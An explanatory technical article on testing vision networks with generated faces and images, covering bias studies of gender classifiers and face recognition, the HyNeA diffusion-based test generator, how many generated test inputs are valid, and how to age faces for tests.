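| New faces sampled from ConfigNet | 39.76 |
| New faces, without the second training stage | 43.05 |
| Original renders | 52.19 |

ConfigNet's faces scored as closer to photographs than the renders did, and training on renders to make the faces controllable did not lower their realism scores. However, the scores are for reproduced and randomly sampled faces, while a tester would use edited ones. A child edited to have a beard could look much less real than the child in the original photograph, and the scores in the table would not reflect the difference.

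To measure control, the researchers edited a photographed face twice, setting one attribute to opposite values, such as blond and black hair. A separate network then estimated how strongly each of 38 attributes was present. With perfect control, the intended attribute would score 1 in the first picture and 0 in the second, and nothing else would change.

| Version of ConfigNet | Attribute switched on | Attribute switched off | Average change in other attributes |
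|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Without the network that compares vectors | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Without the first training stage | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The complete version changed the intended attribute most. The other 37 attributes changed by an average of 0.06, but a few of them could have changed much more. If two flipped completely and the other 35 did not move, the average would be 0.054. In a separate study, 59 people judged 1,771 pairs of pictures. They rated the control higher than the network did for every attribute except an open mouth, and mostly thought that both pictures showed the same person.

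ConfigNet's failures came largely from what the renderer could not produce. The rendered faces had no glasses, so ConfigNet encoded glasses in photographs in unrelated parts of the vector, most often those for skin texture, head shape and eyebrows. Changing the skin of a person with glasses could therefore change the frames too, and an engineer might blame the skin for a test failure that the frames caused. Heads turned further than the renders' limit of 30 degrees caused a similar problem, and changing the head shape made some photographs look rendered.

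### Testing gender classifiers with matched faces

Generated faces are particularly useful for measuring bias, because photographs of two groups usually differ in more than the attribute under study. Suppose a network that classifies gender is wrong for 20% of women with short hair and 2% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair and 10% of the light-skinned women do, the network will be wrong for 16.4% of the dark-skinned women and 3.8% of the light-skinned women. The gap looks like an effect of skin colour, although hair length causes all of it.

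Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to avoid this by generating faces in matched sets. They scored 5,000 faces from a GAN called StyleGAN2 to find the attribute directions, then made 1,000 sets of eight faces. The faces in each set combined light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and a male or female appearance.

The researchers used human ratings as ground truth because they did not trust the generator to produce what they had asked for. Five people rated each face on seven attributes and on how fake it looked. In one case the generator was supposed to produce a woman, but the raters saw a man, so the correct label became "male". The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000, and then removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335. They collected about 520,000 ratings in ten hours at 1.2 cents each, for a total of roughly $6,200.

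They tested two classifiers on these faces and on photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, a rare direct comparison of errors on generated and real faces. Both tests showed more errors for women than for men, and the generated faces were at least as difficult as the photographs. On the photographs, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women, but on the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect once the analysis accounted for the other attributes. Hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all affected errors on the generated faces.

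Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the photographs, in which few light-skinned women have short hair. A developer relying on the photographs would have reason to add more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas one relying on the generated faces would have reason to add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

But the generated faces had confounding attributes of their own. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why long hair did not increase the errors for men. When the researchers changed the faces of dark-skinned men into women's faces, the generator tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would lower its error rate for dark-skinned women in particular. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis could not correct for them. The earrings weaken the finding that skin colour hardly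 matters, since they could have hidden the bias that the photographs showed.

The matched faces help an engineer find the cause of the errors, but representative photographs are still necessary to measure who is affected. Even if short hair causes the errors, dark-skinned women will still be misclassified more often in a population where many of them have short hair.

### Testing face recognition

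Face recognition is harder to test this way because the generated person does not exist, so someone has to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, left that decision to people. They made six versions of each of 100 random faces, male and female with a White, Black or East Asian appearance. They then varied each version's pose, lighting, expression and age one at a time. Their generator, EG3D, had a built-in control for pose. They changed lighting with a separate network, and age and expression with attribute directions. This produced 10,200 pictures, which they used to form 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 pairs meant to show two people of the same race and gender.

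Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two lowest and two highest ratings, averaged the other five, and counted the pair as one person if the average was 0.3 or less. For example, if the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five average 0.25, so the pair counts as the same person even though two of the nine people leaned towards "different".

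Liang and colleagues tested three public recognition networks, measuring the share of same-person pairs that each network rejected (the false non-match rate) and the share of different-person pairs that it accepted (the false match rate). All three networks made the fewest errors on White faces.

| What varied | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three networks had clear racial bias, and one did much worse on Black women |
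| Lighting | Fairly even, except that one network did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three did best on White men |
| Age | All three did worst on Black men |

The human ratings did not differ statistically between the groups, which makes it less likely that the raters caused these gaps. Repeating the analysis with other rating thresholds gave the same trends.

The generator could still cause some of the difference. If its age direction altered the bone structure of Black men slightly more than that of White men, a recognition network would score the Black men's pairs as less similar even if it were equally accurate on all faces. The human check catches such a change only when it is large enough that people think they are seeing someone else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change attributes other than the intended one.

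A further weakness is that Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender using labels that an existing classifier had assigned to 100,000 generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided this method because any bias in the classifier would carry over to the controls. However, people's ratings of gender, age and skin colour in the finished faces agreed well with the intended changes.

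All three networks had scored well on real photographs, but the study does not compare their errors for each group on generated faces with their errors on real people photographed in matching conditions. Its results are good reason to use real photographs to investigate the groups on which the networks did worse, though they do not establish how large the gap between groups would be in a setting such as a border control.

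### HyNeA: steering a diffusion model towards a failure

The bias tests vary attributes that the researchers chose in advance. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a method that instead searches for any change that makes the network under test give a different answer. HyNeA uses ControlNet's design but does not need a collection of example guides.

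1. A diffusion model generates a starting picture from random noise, for example of a pizza.
2. The network under test classifies the picture. The tester chooses the wrong answer that the network should give instead.
3. The program copies part of the diffusion model and connects the copy to the original through layers whose weights are all zero. At first, the copy therefore has no effect.
4. A small trainable component turns the network's answer into a signal with the shape of an image and feeds it into the copy.
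5. The diffusion model generates the picture again, and the program calculates a loss with two terms. One measures the difference in pixels from the starting picture, and the other measures how far the network's answer is from the chosen wrong one.
6. The program traces the loss back through the network and all the denoising steps, and adjusts the copy's weights to reduce it.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until the network's answer changes.

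Step 6 gives the direction in which to change the picture, so the program needs far fewer attempts than a search that uses only the network's outputs. It also requires access to the network's internals.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of a GAN, and GIFTbench, which mixes and perturbs those of a diffusion model. They tested three classifiers of everyday objects (ImageNet), one network that recognises 40 facial attributes (CelebA), and one that detects objects in street scenes. The ranges in the table cover the three ImageNet classifiers.

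| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, ImageNet | 100% | 82% to 95% | 100% |
| Answer outside the original top two, ImageNet | 0% | 12% to 52% | 75% to 84% |
| Structural similarity to the starting picture, ImageNet | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Seconds per test, ImageNet | 64 to 98 | 109 to 121 | 190 to 213 |
| Answers changed, faces | 100% | 1% | 47% |
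| Seconds per test, faces | 221 | 52 | 1,217 |
| Answers changed, street scenes | 100% | – | 72% |

HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 network evaluations per ImageNet test, while Mimicry needed roughly 2,500. Mimicry did badly on faces because it needs a target category to mix towards, and the face generator had none.

A classifier that changes its answer has not necessarily failed, because the correct answer may have changed too. Weissl and colleagues therefore asked people whether the ImageNet pictures still showed the original object. According to 20 valid responses, 79% of HyNeA's pictures did, compared with 29% of Mimicry's and 46% of GIFTbench's. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the realism of HyNeA's pictures at 0.75, Mimicry's at 0.39 and GIFTbench's at 0.44. About a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures may thus not be failures, because the pictures no longer show the original object.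 The comparison with GIFTbench is weak, since it rests on only two kinds of object and four pictures, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

The study has no such check for faces, where it matters most. Weissl and colleagues explain that HyNeA can make an attribute appear or disappear. If it draws glasses on a face and the network then reports glasses, the network is right, but the table counts its answer as changed. The loss discourages large changes to the pixels, but thin frames alter few of them. HyNeA also changed the network's answer for 11% of the other attributes, or about four of the remaining 39, so a tester cannot assume that only the chosen attribute is different.

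### Why stronger steering can lower image quality

Yang and colleagues point out that stronger steering usually takes a diffusion model further from what it learned in training, and that this can degrade its pictures. They describe steering as a compromise, in which the program tries to maximise

E[ *r*(*x*<sub>final</sub>) ] − τ Σ *D*<sub>KL</sub>( steered step ‖ original step )

Here *r* is the reward for the finished picture, such as how strongly it makes a network fail. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each steered step differs from the step the original model would have taken, and τ determines how much that difference counts. If steering shifts the average result of a step by a distance *d* and leaves its variance *v* unchanged, the divergence is *d*²/(2*v*), so doubling *d* quadruples the divergence.

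The original model learned to remove noise from noisy photographs. After a strong push, the unfinished picture may look unlike any of those photographs, so the model's next prediction is less reliable, and the error carries into the remaining steps. Guidance has the same weakness. If the predicted noise at one pixel is 1.0 with the prompt and 0.8 without it, guidance with λ = 7 uses 2.4, which is far from both predictions.

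Weissl and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying HyNeA's learning rate, which determines how much each adjustment changes the copy's weights. With very small adjustments, a test took up to 20 minutes. Larger adjustments cut this to under about 200 seconds, but people rated the pictures as less realistic, and the starting picture's structure changed more. Across the learning rates, the FID correlated strongly with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.82), so they used it to choose the rates for faces and street scenes.

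A search for failures can favor low-quality generated images. Weissl and colleagues found that, for street scenes, GIFTbench mainly degraded the images until the detector stopped working properly.

### How many generated pictures are valid tests?

A valid test image must belong to the intended task, and its label must still be correct. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) measured these two conditions separately for five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing picture, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of a learned image generator, and DeepJanus changes the outline of a handwritten digit.

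Riccio and Tonella used each tool to produce pictures that a network misclassified, starting from the digit 5 or a pizza. From each tool, they collected 100 pictures for handwritten digits, 100 for photographed house numbers and 20 for pizzas. Two people looked at each picture and said what it showed, or that it showed nothing suitable. The study involved 220 people.

The next table gives the number of confirmed failures, calculated from the published results. For each, both people agreed that the picture belonged to the task and still showed a 5 or a pizza.

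| Tool | Handwritten digits (of 100) | House numbers (of 100) | Pizzas (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | – |

A realistic image can still be an invalid test, as Sinvad's house numbers show. Of the 74 images on which the two people agreed, 67 looked like proper house numbers, but only six of those still showed a 5. Many of the others had become a different digit, such as a 1, so a network that read the new digit correctly had not failed.

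The pixel-changing tools kept the label more often because they stayed close to the original picture, but this also keeps them from reaching many new situations. Riccio and Tonella consider the artificial noise these tools add more relevant to security than to ordinary use. Learned generators can move much further from the original, which makes them more useful for exploring but makes their labels less trustworthy. The pizzas are an exception, since all 20 from Feature Perturbations were confirmed failures. With only one category and 20 pictures, it is hard to tell whether this result is due to the image generator or the choice of pizza.

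Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that check pictures automatically. Both use an autoencoder trained on the same pictures as the network under test, and reject a new picture if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. The programs agreed with people on 78% of the pictures. They accepted all of Sinvad's pizzas, although people rejected four of the ten on which they agreed with one another. This difference apparently arose because the pictures were made of familiar textures in a meaningless arrangement. The programs also rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black and white, although people could read 61% of those on which they agreed with one another.

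The programs measure how similar a generated picture is to the training pictures, but testers often want pictures that differ from them. An automatic check could reject a recognisable face under an unusual street lamp, which may be a case missing from the training photographs. The programs also don't check whether the label is correct, so people still have to look at a sample.

### Making a face older without changing anything else

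Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network that marks facial points does worse on older drivers. The engineer has a picture of a 30-year-old and needs one of the same person at 70, with the same pose, expression and lighting.

With a renderer, the engineer can change a face's age and render it again with the same pose and light. IEE-Humans has an age parameter, though it supplies no facial landmarks. The face ages only in the ways that somebody modelled. If the parameter adds wrinkles but doesn't change the eyelids, the test will miss a failure caused by drooping eyelids. If the renderer takes its skin from scans, the engineer may have to use an older person's skin, which also changes the moles and complexion.

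**In a GAN**, the engineer moves the latent vector along an age direction. Liang and colleagues moved each face until an age predictor gave a score of 0.8 out of 1, then used that distance to space two older and two younger versions evenly around the original. Wrinkles, hair and eyelids can change realistically because the generator learned them from photographs, but it also learned other traits that tend to accompany age in them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the men in common face collections are older than the women, so an uncorrected age direction could make a woman look more masculine. It could also add glasses. The engineer can remove both effects by orthogonalisation after scoring the faces for gender and glasses, but must first decide whether grey hair counts as a side effect or as part of ageing.

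**In a diffusion editor**, the engineer asks for the same person at 70 and uses a spatial guide to hold the head in place. The person may hardly age if the prompt guidance is weak, or become a caricature or somebody else if it is strong. An edge map of the young face can suppress signs of aging, because it contains no wrinkles and fixes the firm outline of the jaw. Facial landmarks let the skin change but hold the mouth and eyelids in their youthful positions.

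With either learned generator, the engineer also needs new labels. Suppose the GAN lowers the corners of the mouth by 3% of the size of the face, which is plausible for a man of 70, and the engineer keeps the labels from the younger picture. A network that finds the new corners perfectly then gets an error of 3%. If it is off by a further 2.5% in the same direction, the measured error of 5.5% exceeds IEE's limit of 5%, and the test falsely reports a critical failure. A network that wrongly marks the old positions gets a perfect score. People therefore have to mark the points again on the older face, and should also say whether they still see the same person.
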